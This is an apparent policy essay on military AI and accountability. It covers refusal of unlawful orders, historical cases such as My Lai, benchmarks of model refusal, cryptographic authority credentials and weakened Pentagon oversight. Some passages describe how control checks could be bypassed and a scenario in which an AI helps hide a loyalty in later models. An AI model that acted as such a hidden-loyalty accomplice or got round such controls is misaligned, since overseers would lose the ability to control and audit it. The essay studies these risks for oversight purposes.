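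Airports test this more directly, by sometimes adding a picture of a weapon to the X-ray of a real bag and checking whether the screener notices. A targeting cell could do the same in exercises, planting known schools and hospitals among the proposed targets and reviewing them at the speed it would use in war. If officers caught 45 of 50 when they had half an hour for each and 10 of 50 when they had 86 seconds, their commander would know how many more they miss at the faster pace. If he still ordered that pace in war, he would have made the most important decision about those targets, and should be the first to answer for any schools and hospitals the officers missed.

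## Whether orders can still be refused when software carries them out

Even an officer with plenty of time and good information can receive a criminal order, and the last safeguard is then his refusal to carry it out. Anthropic's Dario Amodei told the New York Times that the military's constitutional protections depend on people "who would, we hope, disobey illegal orders", according to Salon's *Hegseth threatens Anthropic over killer AI limits* (2026). He worried that a swarm of autonomous drones might remove those protections. But soldiers often obey illegal orders, so software could match them without refusing every one.

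### The duty to refuse an unlawful order

Under the US Manual for Courts-Martial, quoted in Prospect's *The weekly constitutional*, a court may infer that a military order is lawful, and a soldier who disobeys it does so at their own risk. The inference doesn't apply to a "patently illegal" order, such as one to commit a crime.

A soldier who obeys also has some protection. Lawfare explains that under Rule for Courts-Martial 916(d), he can plead that he acted under orders, unless he knew they were unlawful or "a person of ordinary sense and understanding" would have known. An essay in the Deccan Herald contrasts an order to shoot a prisoner, which is obviously illegal, with an order to bomb a house that may contain insurgents, which is not obviously illegal. Most orders based on targeting software will resemble the second, so the operator will have no obvious crime to refuse.

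Another article in Lawfare points out that American military law contains no exact definition of an unlawful order and no criminal penalty for failing to disobey one. A soldier who takes part in a massacre can go to prison for murder, but not for failing to refuse the order. The Orders Project (2025), which connects American service members with lawyers, says they risk punishment if they disobey an order that turns out to be lawful or obey one that turns out to be unlawful. John Ford, an Army Reserve lawyer quoted in Outside the Beltway's *Just Following Orders*, says soldiers in combat don't always have time to deliberate.

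The duty to refuse unlawful orders also does little to stop a leader from starting an illegal war. Opinio Juris' *Reforming Military Obedience* (2026) argues that the rules on what soldiers may lawfully do don't fully reflect the legal limits on a government's power to use force. A pilot who must refuse to bomb a hospital may have no duty to refuse to bomb an airfield in a war that Congress never authorised. *The Discipline of Refusal* (Shulkitas, 2026) finds that military doctrine has a clear rule for manifestly unlawful orders but no comparable rule for lawful orders that raise constitutional concerns.

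A leader could exploit these gaps by dividing an unlawful plan into orders that look lawful. To close a legislature, he could send one battalion to the capital, tell another to guard a building, and have a signals unit shut down a telephone exchange for repairs. Each commander might realise only afterwards what he had taken part in.

Troops may carry out an order even when it seems clearly unlawful. In September 2025, American forces attacked a boat off Venezuela and then struck the survivors. *The Duty to Disobey Unlawful Orders* (Orpett, Rosenblatt and Vokey, 2025) discusses why the military carried out the second strike, which legal analysts called clearly unlawful but the administration maintained was lawful. That November, after six members of Congress reminded troops of their duty to refuse illegal orders, President Trump called the lawmakers' conduct "seditious" and worthy of the death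 penalty, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Has It Wrong* (2025). *When Military Leaders Fear Speaking Up, Everyone Is at Risk* (Baumgartner, Chamberlin and colleagues, 2026) argues that officers must be able to challenge questionable orders without fearing retaliation.

### My Lai, Beijing and Moscow

On 16 March 1968, American soldiers entered the Vietnamese village of My Lai expecting to find an enemy unit. They found mostly old men, women and children, and killed between 175 and 500 people. *Military AI* (Probasco and Jang, 2025) recounts how Hugh Thompson, a helicopter pilot, landed several times to help the villagers. He confronted Lieutenant William Calley, who told him to mind his own business. Thompson then went to rescue some of the villagers, and told his crew to shoot the American soldiers if they fired on him or the villagers.

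A few soldiers in Calley's company refused to shoot, but most of those ordered to kill obeyed. Calley, the only person convicted, argued at his court martial that he too had been following orders. The court found him guilty of murdering at least 22 people, and he served about three and a half years, mostly under house arrest.

In May 1989 China's leaders decided to use the army against protesters in Beijing. Major General Xu Qinxian, who commanded the 38th Group Army, refused to lead his troops into the city. In a video of his court martial that leaked in 2025, he said a commander who handled such an order badly could go down in history as a criminal. The court sentenced him to five years in prison. His superiors had already replaced him, and his soldiers went to Beijing under another commander. On the night of 3 June, troops fired on crowds as they advanced towards Tiananmen Square and killed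 at least several hundred people. Witnesses placed the 38th among the units that fired.

In August 1991, Soviet officials including the defence minister and the head of the KGB security service tried to take power from Mikhail Gorbachev and sent tanks into Moscow. Major Sergei Yevdokimov moved some of his tanks to defend the Russian parliament, where Boris Yeltsin was leading the resistance. Officers in the KGB's Alpha unit were unwilling to storm the building, and several generals stalled or contacted Yeltsin's side. Three young men died in the streets, but the attack on parliament never came, and the coup collapsed within three days. Participants disagree about who received a firm order to attack, and generals who had waited to see which side would win had good reason afterwards to describe their hesitation as refusal.

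One brave officer can save lives, as Thompson did, but stopping a government usually takes many people. Xu refused alone, and his superiors had someone else to send. The plotters in Moscow met resistance or delay from several units at once and had little time to find replacements.

### When soldiers defect

Research suggests that conscience is only one reason soldiers abandon a government. Terence Lee's *Defect or Defend* (2015) compares how armies responded to protests in China, the Philippines, Indonesia and Burma. He argues that officers are more likely to defect from a ruler who concentrates power in himself, because officers outside his favoured circle can gain from his fall. The army is more likely to defend a regime whose institutions share power among the elite.

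Eva Bellin (2012) compared the Arab uprisings of 2011 and emphasised the army's organisation, its ties to the protesters, and the size of the protests. An army with its own career structure can survive a president's fall, whereas one run by the president's relatives may not. Theodore McLauchlin (2010) studied rebellions in Syria, Jordan and Iran, and found that favouring one ethnic group can keep soldiers from that group loyal while making others more likely to leave. Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan's *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011) compared 323 campaigns and found that nonviolent ones were much more likely to succeed when members of the security forces defected. Cause and effect are hard to separate, since soldiers also abandon governments that are already losing.

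Almost none of these reasons would apply to a drone, which has no hope of promotion, no relatives in the crowd and no fear of ending up on the losing side. Rulers already try to use troops with weak ties to the people they are sent against, and drones would have no ties at all.

Drones also couldn't encourage one another to refuse. In Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments of the early 1960s, 26 of 40 participants obeyed instructions to give what they believed were the strongest electric shocks. In another version, two other people secretly working for Milgram refused to continue, and only 4 of 40 participants gave the strongest shocks. The participants weren't soldiers, and later researchers have questioned how many believed the shocks were real, but the result fits what happened in Moscow.

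Software would also lack some of the reasons soldiers have for committing crimes, such as revenge. The company at My Lai had suffered dozens of casualties before it attacked the village. Replacing soldiers with software might therefore reduce massacres that begin in the field while making it easier for a leader to order one.

### Law-following AI and developers' rules

One proposal is to build the soldier's refusal into the software. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and colleagues argue that developers should design AI agents to refuse to break a broad set of laws, even when the person they work for tells them to. They call an agent without this restraint an "AI henchman". They would have the law place duties directly on AI agents, as it does on officials, without giving the agents rights. They consider this restraint especially important in government, where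 agents could replace officials who might have refused.

An AI system that obeys the law may still help someone seize power. In a scenario from Forethought, an AI company trains its system to follow any legal instruction, and managers reject further ethical limits because those would reduce productivity. The system then helps hide a loyalty to one person in the next generation of models, because no law forbids it. A military AI agent could likewise carry out each lawful-looking step of a plan to close the legislature.

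Some developers have published rules for their models that go beyond what the law requires. *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) notes that Anthropic forbids its models to help concentrate power illegitimately, and that OpenAI doesn't want its models to erode civic participation. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, compares the model to the "many hands" that people seizing power have traditionally needed. Anthropic wants Claude to refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters, even if the request comes from Anthropic itself. To judge whether a use of power is legitimate, Claude should consider whether the process is fair, whether courts or elections can check the result, and whether the people involved are hiding what they do.

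These rules could catch a plan whose separate steps are legal, but they leave a company to define legitimacy. They describe how the developer wants a model to behave, which training doesn't always achieve. The constitution covers Anthropic's general-purpose models, and the company acknowledges that some specialised models don't fully fit it. A defence ministry would need to know which rules applied to the version it bought.

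Probasco and Jang consider what software might do if soldiers, rather than their leaders, were breaking the law. They imagine a "Thompson drone" over a future My Lai and describe three roles for it. As a tool, it carries out a narrow task, such as filming the village. As a coach, it can recommend a different aim for the mission, for instance by warning Calley that the people below are civilians and urging him to hold fire, but he can still ignore it. As an enforcer, it leaves him no real choice, because it will shoot if he continues.

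The roles overlap. A drone that reports Calley's decision to a higher headquarters is still a coach, but one he would find harder to ignore. This version seems the most useful, because it adds a witness without letting a machine shoot at its own side. It would be much less useful if headquarters had ordered the massacre. Probasco and Jang don't advocate giving AI more authority, and they want research on whether an enforcer would reduce civilian harm.

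### Tests of current models

Few published studies test whether AI models refuse unlawful military orders. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) identifies a study by Mavi and colleagues (2025) as one of the only papers to test language models explicitly against the laws of war. They gave eight models requests that plainly violated those laws and counted refusals as compliance with the law. Most of the models rejected unlawful requests, but they did so less reliably when requests used technical language or asked for computer code.

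*ARMOR 2025* (2026) covers more of the rules. Its 519 prompts come from American doctrine, including the law of war and the rules of engagement, and measure both accuracy and refusal. It reports large differences among 21 commercial and open models, and "systematic failures in alignment". A model can fail this test by getting a rule wrong, so a failure doesn't necessarily show that it would knowingly help with a crime.

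PowerBench has newer and more detailed results, but it doesn't test military orders. Martorell and colleagues wrote 576 requests for help in shifting power, and 192 control requests that models might refuse for other reasons. They sent these to 24 models, half from American developers and half from Chinese ones. The requests varied in setting, in the user's existing power and in how many people would lose power. None specified a method, so violence or fraud in the request couldn't be the reason for a refusal. Another AI model judged whether each answer was a refusal, and agreed with the majority of human judges on 88% of a sample of 60.

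| What the user asks for | Average refusal rate |
|---|---|
| To gain power without taking it from anyone | 3.1% |
| To make someone else lose power | 14.5% |
| To take power from someone else | 23.6% |
| To take power from an individual | 13.8% |
| To take power from a whole society | 41.3% |

The scale of a power grab therefore affected the models' responses, but they usually helped even when a society would lose power. Average refusal rates, including the control requests, ranged from about 1% to 35% across models, so a leader could choose a compliant one. Each model's refusal rate also varied by language. Martorell and colleagues gave the models a plain instruction to be helpful and switched off their step-by-step reasoning, which might have changed some answers. Giving advice on gaining influence is also different from carrying out an armed order.

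A leader who controls a model's standing instructions may be able to change its behaviour without retraining it. *AuAu* (Einwiller, Klabunde and Lemmerich, 2026) found that a simple authoritarian instruction made 15 of 17 models promote more authoritarian attitudes. The study tested the models' answers, not whether they obeyed commands, but a president's staff could try to change a military system's behaviour in the same way if they could write its instructions.

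Armed forces also have legitimate reasons to reduce refusals. A medic who asks about blast wounds, for example, needs an answer. *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (2026) treats refusal of realistic questions from soldiers as a defect, and uses a test set written by US Army veterans. It is difficult to remove that kind of refusal without also removing the model's resistance to a criminal order, so a ministry should test for both kinds of refusal before and after the change.

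These tests don't show how a weapon would behave. A drone may use no language model at all, or it may use one only to write plans while separate software controls the gun. In that case, the model's refusal wouldn't prevent an attack if an operator could enter the target's coordinates by hand. A useful test would be to send unlawful orders through the whole system, including its operator controls, and count how many reached the weapon.

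### The case against weapons that judge legality

A weapon that refuses orders could cause its own side to lose a battle. Suppose an enemy missile crew parks beside an ambulance or paints a red cross on its launcher. A drone with a strict rule against attacking medical vehicles would not attack the launcher, and the enemy would soon use the trick everywhere. A looser rule might lead the drone to destroy real ambulances. The right decision depends on intelligence that may not be in the drone's image, such as a report that the crew unloaded missiles an hour earlier.

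Mistakes would be common even if the software seemed accurate. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 orders are unlawful, and that the software catches 9 of them but wrongly rejects 1% of the lawful ones. It would reject

9 + 0.01 × 9,990 ≈ 109 orders

of which only 9, or about 8%, were unlawful. Commanders would get used to overriding it. They might then override one of the 9 as well.

Annett and Giordano (2025), in *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, argue that only people can assess proportionality, which requires weighing the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage. In their model, "the system performs; the human evaluates". They still want designers to build legal limits into the system, commanders to set limits for the mission, and supervisors in the field to be able to halt it. An operator should be able to stop an attack that the software permits. Letting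 the same operator force an attack that the software has rejected is more dangerous, so an armed force could require a second person to agree.

Supporters of direct command also object on democratic grounds. Trump's June memorandum requires respect for "operational authorities", according to the Associated Press' *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and a weapon that overrules a commander based on its maker's view of the law would hardly comply. Such a weapon would also give the maker more influence over individual operations than a contractual limit would.

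The problem is clearer when a country buys a foreign model. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared ten models and found that Chinese-developed ones were much more likely to refuse a political request about China than the same request about another country. The difference appeared even in open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. An army that built on such a model could import political restrictions that its own legislature never approved.

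These objections are strongest against software that judges every strike and weaker against a few firm rules, such as one that prevents armed drones from operating around the legislature without several people's approval. A weapon can also check who sent an order and whether that person had authority over it, without judging whether the attack is legal.

### How authority credentials work

Blycha and colleagues propose such a check in their "Autonomy Under Law Architecture". It relies on credentials, which are digitally signed statements of what a person or machine may do. A forged or altered credential fails a mathematical test.

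A defence ministry first registers each system and names the officer accountable for it. All later authority comes from this registration. The rules of engagement and the mission plan then become signed documents that pair wording lawyers can read with conditions a computer can check.

The root gives a commander a credential, and the commander can give a subordinate or a drone another credential derived from it. Each delegation can leave authority unchanged or narrow it, but can't widen it. If *A*₀ is the set of actions that the root permits, and *A*₁, *A*₂ and *A*₃ are the sets permitted at each step down, then

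*A*₀ ⊇ *A*₁ ⊇ *A*₂ ⊇ *A*₃

where ⊇ means that the first set contains everything in the second. For the drones hunting launchers in the valley, the credentials might look like this, with invented details:

| Holder | What the credential permits | When it expires |
|---|---|---|
| Root, held by the ministry | Uses of the drones allowed by current law and policy | When authorised people change it |
| Task force commander | Attacks on missile launchers in the valley, with up to 40 drones | After seven days |
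| Squadron commander | The same attacks in the eastern half, with up to 12 drones | After six hours |
| Each drone | The same attacks in the eastern half | At 04:00 |

The squadron commander can't add the western half of the valley, because his own credential doesn't cover it. Before each action, a checker separate from the AI compares the action with the credential. It can allow or deny the action, or send it to a person. In a weapon, the checker could run on its own chip, so it would still work if the enemy jammed the radio.

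A superior can also revoke a credential, which cancels every credential derived from it. A drone out of contact won't receive the revocation, so the expiry time limits how long it can keep using the old authority. An expiry of 20 minutes would be safer than one of two hours, but the drones' authority might run out just as the launchers appeared.

The system also records each decision in a log that users can add to but not rewrite. Each entry contains a code calculated from the previous entry, so if someone changes an old entry, the next entry's code no longer matches it. Anyone who holds an earlier signed copy can detect the change. The log may still be incomplete, because a compromised checker could fail to record an action.

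Blycha and colleagues leave the details of how delegation would work for a later paper, and nobody has yet shown that the checks would be fast or secure enough in combat.

### An order from outside the chain

At 02:40, the defence minister learns that an enemy general may be in a convoy on the coast road. To save time, he uses his own terminal to order the drones to leave the valley and attack the convoy.

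The checker confirms that the message came from the minister, then looks for a series of credentials connecting his authority to these drones. The minister's credential lets him approve rules of engagement but not task a weapon, so the checker rejects the order. It would also reject the order because the drones' credentials cover launchers in the valley, not vehicles on the coast road. The drones continue their mission, and the log records the minister's attempt and the reasons for rejecting it.

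He could telephone the task force commander, but the commander's credential doesn't cover the coast road either, so the commander couldn't pass on that authority even if he wanted to. Someone closer to the root must issue a new credential. Blycha and colleagues would let the ministry require joint approval for certain attacks, for example from a commander and a legal officer. If both agree at 03:10, the drones can leave for the coast road, and the log shows who authorised the change. By then the procedure has taken 30 minutes, and the convoy may have gone.

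An American president's position would be different, because the law allows him to choose another route for an order. A credential system that permanently blocked him from doing so would take away that power. The system could instead require him to sign a change to the route before the drones accepted his order, so that he couldn't bypass the usual chain of command without leaving a record.

Now suppose the squadron commander orders an attack on a bus in the eastern half of the valley and falsely labels it a launcher. His credential is valid, and the place and time are within its limits. If the checker relies on his label, the order passes, so credentials could miss this unlawful order even though they would catch the minister's unauthorised one. Blycha and colleagues accept that the commander and the legal officer must still judge whether a target is military and whether an attack is proportionate.

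### Who should share the root

Whoever controls the root can rewrite the rules. If the minister could change it alone, he could give himself authority over the drones at 02:41, and they would carry out his orders a minute later. The log would accurately record this but wouldn't prevent it.

Blycha and colleagues cite an ancient precedent for dividing this power. In the Chinese state of Qin, a commander held half of a bronze tiger and the ruler held the other half. The halves had to match before the commander could mobilise 50 or more armoured soldiers, except in an emergency signalled by beacon fire. They also cite a story in which a prince arrived with a single carriage to take over an army of 100,000. The halves matched, but General Jin Bi ​doubted the order because the prince had come with so small an escort. He was right, because the prince's half was stolen, but one of the prince's men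 killed the general. Blycha and colleagues address this weakness by tying each credential to a particular registered system and checking every act, so that possessing a credential alone isn't enough. This would help against theft, but less against a rightful holder acting under threat.

A modern root could require signatures from three of five people. Suppose that each has an independent 10% chance of agreeing to an unlawful change. The chance that at least three agree is

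10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.009

or about 0.9%, compared with 10% if one person controls the root. The advantage disappears if the president appoints three of the five and can dismiss them. It would also be much smaller if all five belonged to the same party or used the same insecure device.

The choice of institutions therefore matters more than the number of signatures. The head of government and defence minister have a good claim to two of the five, because they answer for military policy. The senior military commander could hold a third, since the commander knows how a change would affect forces in the field. The legislature could hold the other two, one for the governing party and one for the opposition. The executive could still change the rules with the military commander's agreement, so a country that feared an executive coup might require at least one signature from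 the legislature.

In the United States, Congress has a constitutional basis for requiring its approval of some decisions about military AI, because the Constitution lets it make rules for the armed forces. The President could object that legislators were taking over command. That objection would be strong if Congress had to approve each strike, but weaker if it approved only changes to the rules on who may command AI weapons and what approvals a large domestic deployment needs. A court's approval could be required instead, though judges might refuse to take part in a decision whose legality they may later have to review.

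An emergency rule would still be necessary because an attack could kill several signatories. It might let two signatories extend existing authority for 12 hours, but not create new authority over domestic forces. Technicians who can replace the checking chip or load different software can bypass all five signatories, so the people who protect the root would also need to control that work.

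## Whether outside overseers have the means to check military AI

A secure log helps voters only if Congress, the courts or an independent inspector can obtain it, understand it and act on it. In the United States, two bodies do most of the inspecting. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for Congress. The Pentagon's inspector general works inside the department but reports to both Congress and the Defense Secretary.

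Outside overseers have wide legal access to records, but the government they inspect can still obstruct them. The Defense Secretary can halt an inspector general's inquiry into operational plans or intelligence on national security grounds, provided that Congress is told. The President can dismiss the inspector general, as Trump did in January 2025, along with more than a dozen other inspectors general. A federal judge later found those dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate anyone. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) cites current and former national security personnel who say the administration lowered the level of authority needed to use lethal force. If so, lower-ranking officers can now approve strikes, while the inspectors who would review those strikes have less job security.

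### The responsible-AI office

In 2021 the Pentagon issued a memo with six tenets for responsible AI, on matters such as oversight, testing and monitoring. A small division of the Pentagon's AI office helps the rest of the department follow these tenets. GAO reported on 14 October 2026 that the division had filled only three of its 10 authorised posts as of February. Officials told GAO they were unlikely to fill the vacancies while the AI office restructured after moving under Emil Michael. According to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026), 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's plan for responsible AI were unfinished in April. A council where different parts of the Pentagon share problems did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025.

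GAO also asked about 10 of more than 300 AI projects, including some that identify targets automatically. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) gives some of the answers. Officials on six projects had identified risks in operational use. Four said their project's requirements did not align with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system once it was in service. Most had begun to apply the tenets, and some projects were at an early stage. Ten projects are too few to show how common these problems are, but the answers about monitoring are worrying because software that passed its trials can perform worse later.

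Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, pointed out that the tenets are only a memo, not a department instruction. An auditor who finds a project ignoring them therefore hasn't necessarily found a violation.

The Pentagon agreed to address the staffing and to write a charter for the council. It had done neither by 22 October, though eight days is too short a time to judge by. A better test is GAO's 2023 recommendation that the department make someone responsible for identifying its AI workforce. GAO still listed it as open in 2026. GAO can criticize an agency publicly but cannot compel it to act, and ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing* (2026) reports that GAO has now suggested that Congress order the department to act on the 2023 recommendation.

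### The cuts to operational testing

The Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, independently checks whether new weapons work under realistic conditions. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered it to cut its authorised civilian posts from 126 to 30 and end contractor support within seven days, according to Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). By that September, the office was back up to 45 positions.

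Its oversight list also shrank, from 265 programmes in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025. The number of programmes per civilian post still rose, from

265 / 126 ≈ 2.1 to 173 / 45 ≈ 3.8

This is only a rough measure of workload, because it counts administrative staff and leaves out military staff. The office's evaluators told GAO that they had more programmes than before, some in fields they didn't know. Defense News mentions gaps in electronic warfare, which matter for drones because they have to work while an enemy jams them. The Pentagon also closed the office's directorate for policy and emerging technologies, although it set up new units for cyber and space.

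In February 2026 the list included 15 of about 110 programmes on a fast-track route for buying weapons. Without an earlier figure, it is unclear whether the cuts lowered that share. The evaluators worried that the services could use the route to avoid tests that the law requires for ordinary programmes. The Pentagon seems especially likely to use it for new AI weapons, which it wants quickly. GAO suggested that Congress consider adding fast-track programmes to the office's legal mandate.

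GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) reports that a halted support contract also disrupted evaluators' access to test data for about two months. The evaluators' office lost secure workspaces too, which made it harder to oversee classified work.

### Civilian-harm measures and AI errors

Testing can't catch every fault, so somebody also has to compare what the software identified with what the weapon hit. In 2022 the Pentagon adopted a plan that would have made this easier, with 11 objectives for preventing, recording and investigating harm to civilians. The Pentagon's inspector general found that the department had not fully met any of them by the September 2025 deadline (DoD OIG, 2026). Slow hiring and poor guidance had caused delays from the start. In February 2025, officials proposed eliminating or greatly reducing parts of the programme. Hegseth had announced no decision by April 2026,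 but by then staff had left and the Army had stopped funding a planned database of civilian harm.

The findings don't discuss AI, so any link to AI errors is an inference, but the database is an obvious loss. If five commands each recorded two strikes in which the same software mistook a bus for a launcher, each command might treat its two cases as bad luck, while an analyst who saw all 10 together would suspect the software. The Army's version may not have been good at revealing such patterns, since testers had found it unusable, but the department had no replacement ready.

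DoD OIG also found that the Joint Staff, which supports the Joint Chiefs, had not set common levels of certainty for identifying a target. The Joint Staff replied that the plan asked only for standard wording. Without common levels, one command could attack a target that software had identified with 84% confidence while another could refuse, and an inspector would have no agreed standard for judging either decision.

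Policy officials would not let the inspector general's staff watch a meeting of the programme's steering committee or use the tool that tracked its progress. Some of the record-keeping problems predate this administration. In 2021 the inspector general found that Central Command followed its targeting procedures but that its files on civilian casualties might contain errors and omissions.

The Department of War's *Annual Report on the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence* (2026) confirms that the centre's staff fell from about 40 to nine during 2025. According to unnamed officials in The Intercept's *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026), those nine may not investigate major incidents such as the strike on the school in Minab. Central Command's own team fell from 10 people to one. By May, American forces had used 13,629 munitions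 in Iran, and Central Command's commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, knew of one active investigation into civilian casualties.

AI could make up for some of the lost staff. The centre developed a layer of information about civilians for Maven, and a defence official told The Intercept that it gave civilians better protection. In an exercise, an AI assistant helped Army staff validate such information in 97% less time. The department published no accuracy figure for the faster checks, and somebody still has to investigate after a strike.

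### What Congress receives

The notices and yearly reports that Congress requires on autonomous weapons don't normally cover decision-support software such as Maven. It is also not publicly known whether the Pentagon has notified Congress of any waiver of its directive on autonomous weapons.

Congress also receives a yearly count of civilian casualties. For 2025 the Pentagon acknowledged 153 deaths, excluding people killed in strikes on boats, according to CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026). The monitoring group Airwars recorded reports of at least 224 civilian deaths in Yemen alone that spring. The Pentagon and Airwars may have used different standards of proof, but legislators can't tell from the totals why the counts differ.

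The Pentagon now uses AI to help write reports to Congress. Fortune (2026) quotes Emil Michael saying that he could load the papers into a system and have it draft a report in five hours instead of 200. Congress required 500 reports from the department in 2000 and about 1,400 in 2020. If each took 200 hours, 1,400 reports would occupy about 155 people full time, so it is reasonable for the department to want to save work.

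An official who spends 200 hours on a report may discover that two trials contradict each other, or that a promised trial never happened. AI drafting may miss such problems, and a program can't report a test result that somebody left out of the documents it was given. Michael also supervises the AI office and chairs the board that waives rules, so some of these reports may concern his own decisions. Nobody has shown that AI drafted a misleading report on AI weapons, but Congress could still ask the department to attach the source documents and name an official who had checked them.

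### Secrecy and judicial review

Even an accurate report may reach very few people. For the most secret Pentagon programmes, the law lets the Defense Secretary limit some information to the chair and senior minority member of each defence committee. These members can't easily ask an outside engineer whether the department's explanation makes sense. A public list from the Pentagon's inspector general (now the Department of War OIG) includes 14 open recommendations on a classified programme but omits their content. Nothing suggests that this programme involves AI. If a classified programme did, secrecy would add to the problem Ashley Deeks describes, in which even officials with full clearance can't explain the system's output.

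Judges rarely review military strikes. In 1998 American missiles destroyed a pharmaceutical factory in Sudan that officials had linked to chemical weapons. The owners sued, and in 2010 the federal appeals court in Washington ruled that judges could not second-guess the decision to attack. In 2017 the same court rejected a case from the families of two Yemeni men killed by a drone. Judge Janice Rogers Brown agreed that precedent required that ruling, but she called congressional oversight "a joke—and a bad one at that" and asked who would check the executive if judges did not.

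The government can also keep evidence out of court. After a bomber crashed in 1948, the widows of three civilians on board asked for the accident report. The Air Force said releasing it would expose military secrets, and the Supreme Court accepted this in 1953 without reading the report. A victim's daughter read it in 2000. It described maintenance failures but gave no details of the secret equipment on board. A later court declined to treat the Air Force's claim as fraud. The families of people killed by faulty targeting software could have the same problem, because evidence of the fault might also show how the software works.

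Suing the manufacturer may not help either. In July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. Relatives sued the government and the companies that built the ship's Aegis combat system, which tracks aircraft and guides missiles. A federal appeals court dismissed both claims in 1992 because the deaths arose from combat.

### Records needed to reconstruct one strike

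Investigators could still establish much of what happened aboard the *Vincennes*, because Aegis had recorded its data on tape. Crew members had reported that the aircraft was descending towards the ship, as an attacking fighter might, but the tapes showed it climbing. The system had therefore measured the flight correctly, and the crew had misread or misreported the data.

For an AI-assisted strike, an auditor would need more than that, because the software may also have proposed the target.

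| What the auditor has to establish | Records needed | How they could be lost |
|---|---|---|
| What the software received | The original images and reports, with their dates | A unit deletes old video to save space |
| Which software ran | The exact version, settings and standing instructions | An update replaces them |
| What the officer saw | The display, including any confidence score or warning | The system saves only the final target |
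| What the officer did | Time spent, files opened and reasons for approval | The log shows only a click |
| Who set the limits | Changes to thresholds, the rules of engagement and legal advice | Someone gives the instruction by telephone |
| What the weapon hit | Images taken afterwards and reports from people on the ground | Nobody investigates |

An auditor who has the original data and software can rerun the identification. Suppose a drone destroyed a water tanker that the software had identified as a missile launcher. If the saved version makes the same mistake in 97 of 100 reruns, the fault is in the software or its data, and other tankers are probably in danger. If it makes the mistake in only three, the cause may be a rare error or a missing input. Without the exact version, a rerun may show only how the current software behaves.

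No published American rule appears to require the forces to keep all of these records for every target that decision-support software proposes. GAO's general framework for AI, which covers data, governance, performance and monitoring, gives auditors a sensible list of subjects to examine, but it isn't a rule about which records to keep after an attack.

Auditors wouldn't have to reconstruct every strike. Suppose they picked 300 at random from a campaign of 13,000. If 2% of all the strikes hit the wrong target, the chance that the sample would include at least one of these is

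1 − 0.98³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.998

or almost certain. If they found none, they could be about 95% confident that the true rate was below 1%, which still allows for up to 130 mistaken strikes. The calculation assumes that the auditors choose the sample themselves and recognise every mistake in it. Central Command's one remaining civilian-harm specialist couldn't reconstruct 300 strikes, but a team of 30 might manage it at 10 strikes each.

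### The department's case for lighter oversight

Hegseth told the test office to eliminate functions that were redundant or not required by law, and projected savings of $300 million a year. Cutting 96 posts would save that much only if each cost over $3 million a year, so most of the savings would presumably come from contractors and other spending. In November 2025 he argued that the Pentagon should "increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk". The argument has some merit, because a soldier who waits two years for a tested drone may have to fight without one.

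Elbridge Colby, the Under Secretary for policy, told the inspector general that the department was obeying the law because the civilian protection centre still had full-time staff. He saw no need for a plan to ensure compliance, and thought the centre and its policy should reflect the current leaders' priorities. The inspector general replied that the law also gives the centre specific work to do. Army Secretary Dan Driscoll told a House hearing that some of the disruption came from restructuring, according to Military Times' *Congress clashes with Pentagon over civilian harm reduction program* (2026). Adam Smith, the committee's senior Democrat, did not believe the department was only moving the work elsewhere. The Pentagon may partly restore the programme, according to Rose and Allam's *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026).

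Some evidence supports the department's side. GAO found that the reorganisation had streamlined some of the test office's processes. Some programmes left the oversight list because their testing was complete or because the Pentagon had cancelled or merged them. GAO also did not identify any weapon that had reached troops with a fault that went undetected because of the cuts.

That last finding is weaker than it looks, because the office most likely to discover such a fault lost its staff. The department also hasn't shown that the cuts were harmless. By May 2026 the test office had not sent Congress a required report on how the reorganisation had affected its work. GAO also found no plan to review the effects of wider cuts to the Pentagon's civilian workforce, according to Air Force Times' *Pentagon failed to assess impact of cuts to civilian workforce, watchdog finds*.

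### A defence committee with powers of inquiry

Germany's parliament has a stronger way to reconstruct a strike. The constitution lets its defence committee act as a committee of inquiry, with power to summon witnesses and demand files. The committee must open an inquiry if a quarter of its members ask.

In September 2009 a German colonel in Kunduz, Afghanistan, called in American aircraft to bomb two fuel tankers that the Taliban had stolen. The bombs killed about 100 people, many of them civilians. That November a newspaper revealed that the defence ministry had received early reports of civilian casualties, and Franz Josef Jung, who had been defence minister during the bombing, resigned from the cabinet. The committee opened an inquiry in December and questioned the colonel, senior officials and Chancellor Angela Merkel. It heard much of the evidence in secret, took almost two years and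 split largely along party lines over the colonel's conduct.

In Congress, a committee's majority normally controls its subpoenas, so a president's party can block an inquiry when it holds the majority. Democrats will be able to demand the records of the Minab strike after they take over the committees in January, though the administration may resist in court. If Congress adopted the German rule, a quarter of a defence committee's members could demand those records whichever party held the majority. The members would still need staff who could read software logs, and the Pentagon would need to have kept those logs.
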